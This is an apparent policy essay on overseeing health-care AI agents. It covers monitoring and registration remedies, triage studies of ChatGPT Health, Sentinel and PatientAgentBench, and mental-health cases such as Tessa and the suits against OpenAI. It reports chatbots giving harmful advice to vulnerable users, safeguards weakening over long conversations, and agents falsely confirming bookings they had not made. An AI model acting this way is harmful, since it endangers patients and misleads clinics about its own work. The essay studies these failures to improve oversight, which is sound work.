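| A caller describes chest pain to an agent meant only for booking | The agent is office software unless someone intends it to give advice | The agent is an appointment tool, and nobody has changed its purpose |

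In *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), Chakraborty and Setty class appointment tools as minimal-risk. For software that takes notes during consultations, they would exempt a tool that only transcribes speech, but would treat one that affects how clinicians interpret or prioritise medical information as high-risk. By that reasoning, a booking agent that decides which callers to put through first seems less clearly minimal-risk.

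If the clinic reads its transcripts, finds that the agent has been advising people with chest pain, and lets it continue, a US regulator could cite the clinic's knowledge as evidence of intent. An EU regulator could argue that the clinic had accepted a new purpose. A clinic that never reads its transcripts would find it easier to say that it only meant the agent to book appointments. A court might still find it negligent for not reading them, but the intended-use rules give deployers a reason to avoid surveillance.

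### What a model provider cannot see or stop

A model provider that publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can no longer refuse a deployment, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The licence can forbid medical use, but the provider won't see the requests a clinic sends to the model and can't switch the clinic's agent off.

In late 2026 the best downloadable models were only some months behind the best closed models. If model providers required approval for every health deployment, a clinic could avoid the delay by switching to a downloadable model and lose little capability. A regulator's approval requirement could still apply to the clinic, because it wouldn't depend on who hosts the model.

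Under a zero-retention contract, the model provider processes the call but doesn't keep it, so its staff can't read it later. A classifier could still check each call as it passes through and save only a count, for instance of callers with chest pain who got an ordinary appointment, which would reveal a sudden rise. But clinicians couldn't check whether the classifier was right, and the provider couldn't search old calls for a fault it learned about later. Both would require the clinic to keep its own records.

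Some products use models from several companies. Innolitics cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc used OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service as well as Google's models. Each company might see only part of a conversation, and it is unclear which of them would approve the product. The application developer can see the whole exchange, so it is better placed to monitor the product.

### Remedies

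The most direct remedy is to limit what the agent can do. UpDoc's lock is one example. In 2024, Innolitics advised device makers to constrain inputs and outputs so that people couldn't use a medical device as if it were ChatGPT. For the booking agent, a separate detector could flag calls that mention symptoms or self-harm and transfer them to a person before the agent replied.

Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of callers with a possible heart problem and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other calls. At 200 calls a day, the receptionist gets about four unnecessary transfers a day. Without the detector, the agent gives an ordinary appointment to roughly one caller a month with a possible heart problem. With the detector, this would happen about once every 20 months if the detector and the agent made mistakes independently. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a caller who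 describes a heart attack in unusual words could confuse both. The clinic also needs someone to take the transferred calls, or at night a clear message telling callers how to get emergency help.

This remedy works with downloaded models and under zero-retention contracts, and it can protect the first caller with chest pain, but the deployer or application developer has to install it. The FDA probably couldn't require it for an agent that counts as office software unless Congress changed the law.

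A model provider could also look for changes of role in its traffic. It should check the agent's replies, which would show whether the agent passed the call on or gave advice. Counting callers who mention symptoms wouldn't be enough, because a clinic's callers will always do so. The provider could also compare the agent's instructions and tools with those the developer originally declared. A new instruction to assess urgency is much easier to spot than a gradual change in conversations.

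Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 applications have moved into high-risk roles, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 2,880 applications, of which 900, or about 31 per cent, would actually be in high-risk roles. Reviewing 2,880 applications is far less work than reviewing all 100,000 before launch. But people would already have used the agents in those roles, and the provider would miss every agent running on a downloaded model.

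A duty to notify would require deployers to tell the model provider or a regulator when an agent's role changes. This works when a clinic deliberately adds symptom advice, because someone makes that decision and can report it, but it doesn't help with changes nobody has noticed. A better rule would also require the clinic to search its transcripts every month and report if the agent had given advice about symptoms. Regulators would have to make reporting safe, perhaps by adapting the FDA's protection for device makers and promising not to treat a timely report as proof that the clinic intended the new use.

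Agent registration would require each deployer to record the agent's job, the model and version it uses, and who is responsible for it. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but a clinic that thinks it has an appointment tool would have no reason to enter it there. A useful register would have to cover every agent that answers calls for a health service, whatever its stated purpose. The register alone wouldn't reveal that an agent's role had changed. But if one clinic discovered the fault with chest pain, a regulator could use the register that day to warn the other 999 clinics with the same agent, including any that run it on their own servers.

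## Failures in medical triage and which regime would find them

A register of agents can spread a warning only after someone has found a fault. In medical triage, outside researchers have found many of the known faults by giving simulated cases to general-purpose models that the public already uses. A competent tester could have found several of these faults before launch, but others appeared only when ordinary people asked the questions.

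### ChatGPT Health and the disputed asthma case

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers health questions and suggests how urgently to see a clinician. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history alone and once with test results added. The researchers collected 960 replies by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

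ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians on the research team used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a triage nurse or a web search would have done better.

In the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases and badly on the most and least urgent. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 replies about patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its rating changed in 32 of 240 replies with a comment from a friend or relative, compared with 8 of 240 without one.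 About half of all these changes were towards less urgent care. Race and sex made no significant difference, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

The 64 emergency replies covered only worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 replies about textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Across all 192 replies, it missed about one in six emergencies, compared with about one in two in the first set, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies a tester picks.

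An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The test did forbid clarifying questions, which a patient's chatbot would normally be free to ask. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the format matters. They gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got these results for the four emergency cases:

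| How the team presented the case | How the model had to answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17 per cent |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50 per cent |
| A patient's own words | One of four letters only | 21 per cent |

All the free-text replies counted as under-triage still told the patient to see a doctor soon, even though free-text replies look worst in the results. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. AI graders often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled free-text replies as safe.

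That clinician also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn the judgement of three, but most of the errors in the original study come from a case that doctors disagree about.

OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right, because the 52 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their results can't show that it is safe. Newer models still miss some serious cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 replies to high-risk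 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### What happens when people ask the questions

Typical conversations could go better or worse than the Mount Sinai test, and the best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

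When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

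The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

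Standard benchmarks did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario. When another AI model played the patients, it chose the right care 57 per cent of the time, and its results for each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people.

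The trial used models from 2024, and its participants weren't ill or frightened. Current models may be better at drawing out symptoms. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37 per cent of free-text replies asked the patient at least one question. But only testing on people can show whether this closes the gap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has put the patient's problem into clear words. Its test scores whether a model asks key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

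A bad benchmark score is a good reason to reject an agent, but approval requires more than a good score. The further evidence can be gathered before launch. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the researchers' and doctors' time would have cost far more. No patient was at risk because the illnesses were imaginary. A model provider could require a similar trial of the booking agent. Volunteers would read that they have felt tired since Monday and have an aching arm, then phone to move a check-up and decide for themselves what to mention.

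Unlike the chatbots in the trial, the booking agent can transfer the call itself if it recognises a possible emergency, so the caller doesn't have to choose between several suggestions. But it still depends on the caller mentioning the symptom, which is probably less likely when someone has phoned about an appointment date.

### Routine requests from patients with complicated health

Amazon's *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the published test closest to the booking agent. It gave ten models the same 15 tools for jobs such as booking appointments, requesting prescriptions and changing a patient's pharmacy. Another AI model played the patient, with a medical history, a reason for making contact and a personality. The agent could see the patient's record but had to find out the patient's concern by talking. Two AI graders checked the conversation and the use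 of tools against 102 criteria that clinicians helped develop.

Each model handled 1,200 scenarios. Every model had a pass rate of at least 93 per cent for task completion, but pass rates for triage ranged from 32 to 88 per cent. To do well on triage, an agent had to ask relevant questions, connect the patient's symptoms and risks, and recommend a suitable level of care.

Agents built on every model reliably escalated clear emergencies. The hardest cases were routine administrative requests from patients with complicated health. For example, when a patient who was taking several medicines and getting steadily worse asked to change pharmacies, the agents often made the change without asking how the patient was. Triage scores also fell when the simulated patient was terse, stoic or sceptical.

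An agent can fail triage just by skipping a sensible question, so a failed score doesn't mean a patient would have come to harm. The team also deliberately made two-thirds of the scenarios complicated. Its AI graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored triage about half a point lower than clinicians did on a five-point scale. The same two models took the top two places in the ranking, and although the team hid the models' names from the graders, they may still have favoured their own style. The results also come from simulated patients, which poorly predicted how real people would do in the Oxford trial.

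The results are fairly encouraging for the man with chest pain, because he states his symptom and a strong current model would probably recognise it. However, Amazon instructed the agents to act as health assistants and escalate urgent situations. A booking agent instructed only to fill the calendar might do worse.

A harder case for the booking agent is a woman with heart failure who asks to postpone her check-up because she has been too tired to leave the house. The agent can complete its task correctly by offering her a date next month. If it can see only the calendar, it has no information about her heart failure. A tester who stages only dramatic emergencies would miss this problem and approve the agent.

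The benchmark also shows why a reviewer should look at triage separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94 per cent of conversations on clinical safety but only 36 per cent on triage. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60 per cent on triage. A clinic that moved from the smaller model to the larger one could make its agent worse at triage without seeing much change in the overall score.

Some faults were more mundane. The weakest model often confirmed bookings it hadn't made, and some stronger ones confirmed a different date from the one they had booked, much as GPT-3 mishandled a patient's time limit in Nabla's trial. A clinic could find these errors on the first day by automatically checking the agent's confirmations against the calendar.

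Vatanparvar and colleagues then added rules about clinical screening and safety to an agent's instructions. Pass rates rose to nearly 99 per cent on every measure, without any change to the underlying model. The same team wrote the rules and the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, a review before launch looks much more worthwhile if the faults it finds are this easy to fix.

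### Sentinel, missed emergencies and false alarms

AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, uses Sentinel, an agent built for triage, to sort readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight. For each reading, Sentinel looks up the patient's history, medicines and notes, then rates the case as emergency, urgent, monitor or no issue. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 500 past readings. Three clinicians from a panel of six rated each reading, and at least two of the three agreed on 467.

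The clinicians judged that 104 of those readings needed action within a day and 363 did not. The team also tried two simpler systems, one that raised an alert when a reading crossed a fixed limit and one that compared each reading with the patient's recent ones. The last two rows below describe hypothetical systems, added for comparison.

| System | Missed, out of 104 that needed action | False alarms, out of 363 that didn't | Correct overall |
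|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 12 | 52 | 86 per cent |
| Fixed limits | 2 | 148 | 68 per cent |
| Patient's own recent range | 85 | 22 | 77 per cent |
| Flag nothing | 104 | 0 | 78 per cent |
| Flag everything | 0 | 363 | 22 per cent |

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure, because a system that flagged nothing would be right more often than either of the simpler systems, yet would miss every patient who needed help. Counting only missed cases is just as misleading, because the best system would then be one that flagged everyone. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier home-monitoring trials partly to staff receiving more alerts than they could handle.

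Two benchmarks of advice to patients count the two kinds of error separately for the same reason. *CARE-Bench* (2026) counts missed care and unnecessary care at two thresholds, whether the patient needs a professional at all and whether the need is urgent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) finds that even strong models make both kinds of error and change their advice when irrelevant details of the wording change.

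If the clinic's booking agent raised false alarms at Sentinel's rate of 14 per cent, the receptionist would get about 29 unnecessary transfers a day, while only about 12 callers a month have a possible heart problem. Staff might ignore the transfers or switch them off, and the man with chest pain would again get an ordinary appointment.

Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. It matched the clinicians on only 45 of 80 urgent readings, but it rated most of the other 35 as emergencies. The team also judged each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading. By that standard, individual clinicians caught 60 per cent of emergencies and Sentinel caught 97.5 per cent.

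These results are promising, but they come from the company that built the agent, using its own patients' readings from a single day. The sample included only 24 emergencies, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79 per cent. Any two clinicians agreed on about 60 per cent of readings, so the reference answers are uncertain. The clinicians typically spent less than half a minute on each prepared summary, so their performance is a weak measure of careful human triage. Two doctors later defended most of Sentinel's 17 most extreme escalations, but they could see its reasoning, and they didn't review the 38 readings that it had rated too low.

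Sentinel is still much easier to approve than the booking agent. Its triage role is explicit, so a reviewer knows what to test. It also starts from a measurement and a medical record, whereas the booking agent depends on what a caller happens to mention.

### Who could have found each failure

The four questions give different answers for the four systems:

| Failure | Who could have stopped the deployment? | What test would have shown it? | Who found it? | How long did it take, and how many people were exposed? |
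|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health rates worsening asthma as less than an emergency | OpenAI, as both model provider and deployer | Staged asthma cases | Researchers at Mount Sinai | Testing began 2 days after launch and the results appeared after 47, when the service had reached millions. The number with such an attack is unknown |
| People choose care no better with a 2024 chatbot than without one | The companies offering the chatbots, though Meta couldn't recall Llama 3 once people had downloaded it | A trial with volunteers | Researchers at Oxford | The journal published the results 16 months after the trial ended. Millions of people were already asking chatbots for medical advice |
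| Agents handle routine requests without asking about symptoms | The deployer, or a model provider that knew about the agent | Simulated requests from patients with complicated health | Researchers at Amazon | The test exposed no patients. The number exposed to similar agents is unknown |
| Sentinel rates some readings too low | AnsibleHealth, or its model provider if it knew about the use | Comparison with clinicians on past readings | AnsibleHealth's own team | The test exposed no patients. The number affected in live use is unknown |

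Staged or recorded cases would have been enough to reveal three of these failures, so a reviewer could have asked for tests using such cases before launch. But having a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a company will find or fix every fault. OpenAI had already developed HealthBench, which includes emergency triage, when it launched ChatGPT Health. The FDA's proposed tests of escalation would help only if they included worsening asthma as well as strokes.

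Testing whether people leave out symptoms or ignore good advice requires real users, but they can be volunteers pretending to be ill. Bean and colleagues recommend such testing before any public deployment in health care.

Researchers could settle whether same-day care is safe for someone with the disputed asthma symptoms only by following many similar patients who received different advice and comparing their outcomes. Outcomes also matter when an agent's ratings are correct, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Kim and colleagues describe the Tele-HF trial, in which daily telephone monitoring of heart failure patients did not reduce deaths or readmissions. In a later trial, TIM-HF2, doctors were available around the clock to respond, and deaths fell by 30 per cent. Sentinel has no comparable evidence yet. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues regard tracking health outcomes as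 a long-term aim for general-purpose AI, partly because different organisations hold the data.

The Mount Sinai study was a form of surveillance because outsiders were examining a product already in use, although they tested it with invented patients. It was also far quicker than the process of exposing some faulty medical devices, which took years. But the researchers couldn't see real conversations or withdraw the product, and they tested it only once. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do.

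Outside researchers also tend to test well-known products that are easy to access. They are unlikely to phone a single clinic's booking agent pretending to have chest pain, so the clinic, the company that built the agent or the model provider would have to arrange those calls.

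## Failures in mental-health crises and which regime would find them

A tester can simulate a call about chest pain in a few sentences, but a suicidal crisis can build up over months of conversation, sometimes without a single message that would alarm a stranger. The best-known failures came to light through screenshots and lawsuits rather than tests before launch, so much of the evidence comes from court complaints, which set out one side's allegations.

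### Tessa

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline volunteers that it would move towards a "fully automated resource", a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA planned to close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her weight-loss advice, including a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell provided screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

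Researchers designed Tessa to choose from prewritten replies and tested that version. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, added a feature that could generate new replies. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said the charity never heard about it and would have refused.

The scripted design had weaknesses too. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm, and that it could miss signs of risk. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities.

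Tessa's audience had probably changed as well. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for adult women at risk of developing an eating disorder. People looking for a helpline would have included many who already had an eating disorder, and dieting advice that sounds harmless to others can make their illness worse.

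Approving the original chatbot would have prevented this only if the approval had lapsed when Cass changed the software. A new test would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, since Maxwell found it by starting with an ordinary question.

Complaints also provided some surveillance. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. That text soon disappeared. Cass said it was part of the original script, which the designers denied. Cass also described a second complaint, in early 2023, about the generative feature, and said it had fixed the problem at once. Both fixes seem to have covered only the reply in question. Nobody appears to have asked what else the chatbot might say, and it stayed online for seven months after the first complaint.

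### Character.AI and the first settlements

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October of that year. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no details of the terms and no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

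The settlement may have been the best result for the families, but now no trial will establish what Character.AI had tested, what its monitoring had detected, or when its staff learned of the danger.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. It also alleges that the systems never stopped a conversation and that an image Adam uploaded on the day he died scored zero for self-harm risk.

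The complaint also blames a change in ChatGPT's instructions. It alleges that until May 2024, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that new rules then required it to give users space to feel heard and never quit the conversation.

OpenAI denies liability. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months, and that he got around its safety features. Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, the software repeatedly detected the danger but lacked a further step for when its referrals didn't work. A rule that sent an account to a trained reviewer after its fifth message above 90 per cent would have brought Adam's conversations to someone's attention.

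Many more cases followed. There were about two dozen in July 2026, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December, a San Francisco court was handling 33 together (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Whether the law makes OpenAI responsible was still undecided that day (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). In a separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, a judge declined in April to wait for the state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

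Florida sued OpenAI too, in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents.

One of the October lawsuits describes a crisis that would have been unusually hard to detect. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations and convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If those sessions were typical, a classifier that looks for explicit talk of suicide could have missed the problem, and so could a tester who staged only explicit requests.

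### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer after many messages over a long period. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, but didn't explain how.

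A likely explanation is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. In a short exchange, an alarming message makes up most of that text, and safety training has taught the model how to respond to it. After 300 messages, the same message is a small part of the text. Much of the rest is the model's own earlier replies, and it tends to continue in the same manner. If it has been warm and agreeable for weeks, or has accepted that a dark subject is only for a story, it is less likely to suddenly refuse.

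Long conversations would be riskier even without this effect, because they give the model more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 300 messages is about 26 per cent. The complaint alleges that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025.

A test that sends one message and grades one reply can estimate how often an agent fails at the start of a conversation, but it can't show whether the failure rate is higher by message 300. To find out, a tester would send the same message at the start of a conversation and again after 10, 100 and 300 earlier messages, and compare the results.

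The Raine complaint quotes OpenAI's own documents, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 per cent on single-message tests about instructions for self-harm but 73.5 per cent on tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a perfect score on the single-message tests gave little assurance about the results of the longer ones.

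The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it for a different kind of test, because another three months of testing with single messages would probably have produced the same perfect score.

Some evaluations now use whole conversations. In MindEval, a benchmark that Vatanparvar and colleagues describe, an AI system conducts a therapy session of 20 to 40 turns with a simulated patient. All the leading models tested scored below 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. These scores measure skill as a therapist, not how often a model would fail someone in danger. Forty turns is also short compared with months of daily use. In PatientAgentBench, which uses conversations about health care in general, one of the strongest models' remaining faults was leaving out crisis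 resources in an emergency.

Recorded conversations could provide longer tests. In Williams and colleagues' method, a new model writes the next reply in an old conversation, which would show how it responds at message 300. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test wouldn't show whether the new one would have led the user to the same point.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

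Two months after its August post, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), probably the best-documented example of surveillance by a model provider. The company estimated how often signs of three problems appeared in ChatGPT's traffic and tested whether an update had improved the replies.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Acceptable replies in difficult tests, before and after the update |
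|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 77 and 91 per cent |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 27 and 92 per cent |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 50 and 97 per cent |

The figure for users with suicidal thoughts counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. Some users appear in more than one row. A share of 0.15 per cent is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users.

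To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like and how ChatGPT should respond, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used them to assess real conversations. The company warned that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot. For example, suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of those 150,000 people and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 634,000 people, but only 135,000 of them, or about 21 per cent, would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

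OpenAI estimated that its 3 October update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65 per cent. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

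These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what share of replies were still unacceptable, which is needed to judge the remaining danger. A fall of 65 per cent could mean a fall from 10 per cent of replies to 3.5, or from 1 per cent to 0.35. The test scores don't provide that share, since OpenAI chose difficult cases that don't represent ordinary traffic. If it chose them partly because the previous model had failed on them, almost any new model would have looked better. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, and none of the figures show what happened to the users.

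Besides changing the model, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Tests before the next launch can then catch faults that were first found through surveillance.

### Why the disclosure came when it did

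OpenAI published its figures nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT, although it had been training its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. The lawsuits probably affected the timing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that the Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's August post came out on the same day. OpenAI said in the post that it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner. A week later, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan and started sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.

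The lawsuit can't have prompted all this work, however, because OpenAI was already trying to build better tests for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 earlier in August, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company deserves some credit for that, but it made GPT-5 the default model before those tests were ready. A version from that month later scored 27 per cent on the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. A reviewer who had insisted on finishing the tests first could have found the weakness before launch.

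Publishing the October figures was also voluntary. OpenAI could choose what to measure, when to publish and whether to publish again, and it warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

### The four questions

| | Tessa | Character.AI | ChatGPT in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped the deployment? | NEDA or Cass | Character.AI | OpenAI, as both model provider and deployer |
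| What test would have shown the problem? | Questions from people with eating disorders, repeated after the software changed | Probably long staged conversations in which the user is a teenager | The same request at the start of a conversation and after hundreds of messages |
| Who found it? | People who tried the chatbot and took screenshots | A bereaved family made it public | OpenAI, at an unknown date. A bereaved family made a fatal case public |
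| How long did it take, and how many people were exposed? | Seven months from the first known complaint to the shutdown. The number of users is unknown | The lawsuit came in the year of Sewell's death. The number exposed is unknown | 15 months from GPT-4o's launch to OpenAI's public acknowledgement. Up to 150,000 a week per 100 million users, if October 2025 was typical |

Provider approval would have added little in the last two cases, because the company would have been approving its own product. An outside reviewer could have required testing in long conversations before launch. NEDA was well placed to refuse Tessa's new feature, but only if Cass told it clearly what had changed.

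### State laws and the FDA's advisers

US states began passing laws on AI and mental health in 2025. Most either forbid a use of AI or set rules for what companies must do during a conversation. None of the laws discussed below requires anyone to examine a chatbot before launch.

| Law | Main rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, August 2025 | Nobody may offer AI therapy to the public. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work | Prohibition |
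| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406, 2025 | Companies may not represent that an AI system can provide mental health care | Prohibition, mainly of claims |
| New York's law on AI companions, in force from November 2025 | A companion must have a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service | Surveillance of each conversation, with no duty to report results |
| California, Senate Bill 243, in force from January 2026 | An operator of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and report to the state each year from July 2027 | Surveillance |

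California's law comes closest to requiring what OpenAI did voluntarily. As passed, it makes operators report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number has the same weakness as the counts in MAUDE. A chatbot that fails to recognise a crisis makes no referral, so a low count could mean either that few users were in danger or that the chatbot missed them. The reports would be more useful if they also included the results of clinicians' reviews of a random sample of conversations.

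A ban on AI therapy is simple to enforce against a company that advertises an AI therapist, but much harder to apply to a general chatbot that a lonely user gradually comes to treat as one. Neither a ban nor California's companion chatbot law seems to cover a woman who tells a clinic's booking agent that she won't be alive for her next appointment. The agent doesn't offer therapy, and California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service.

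The FDA would add approval before sale, at least for products that claim to treat an illness. On 6 November 2025, it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with depression, and about variants such as one sold without a prescription and one for children. Even if the FDA requires the randomised trials that the advisers discussed, a trial of a prescription product for depression would not test a chatbot that a teenager starts using for homework and later confides in.

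### The privacy cost of watching

Surveillance of crisis conversations means examining things that users may have told nobody else. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which a user appeared to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

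The argument for this policy is practical as well as moral. If people expect the police to come, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. OpenAI offered no evidence of how many people would do this. False alarms are easier to quantify. With the hypothetical classifier described earlier, almost four in five police visits would be to people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning.

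The Raine complaint is the main evidence on the other side. If its figures are right, protecting Adam's privacy from human reviewers also meant that nobody who could have helped him knew what he was writing.

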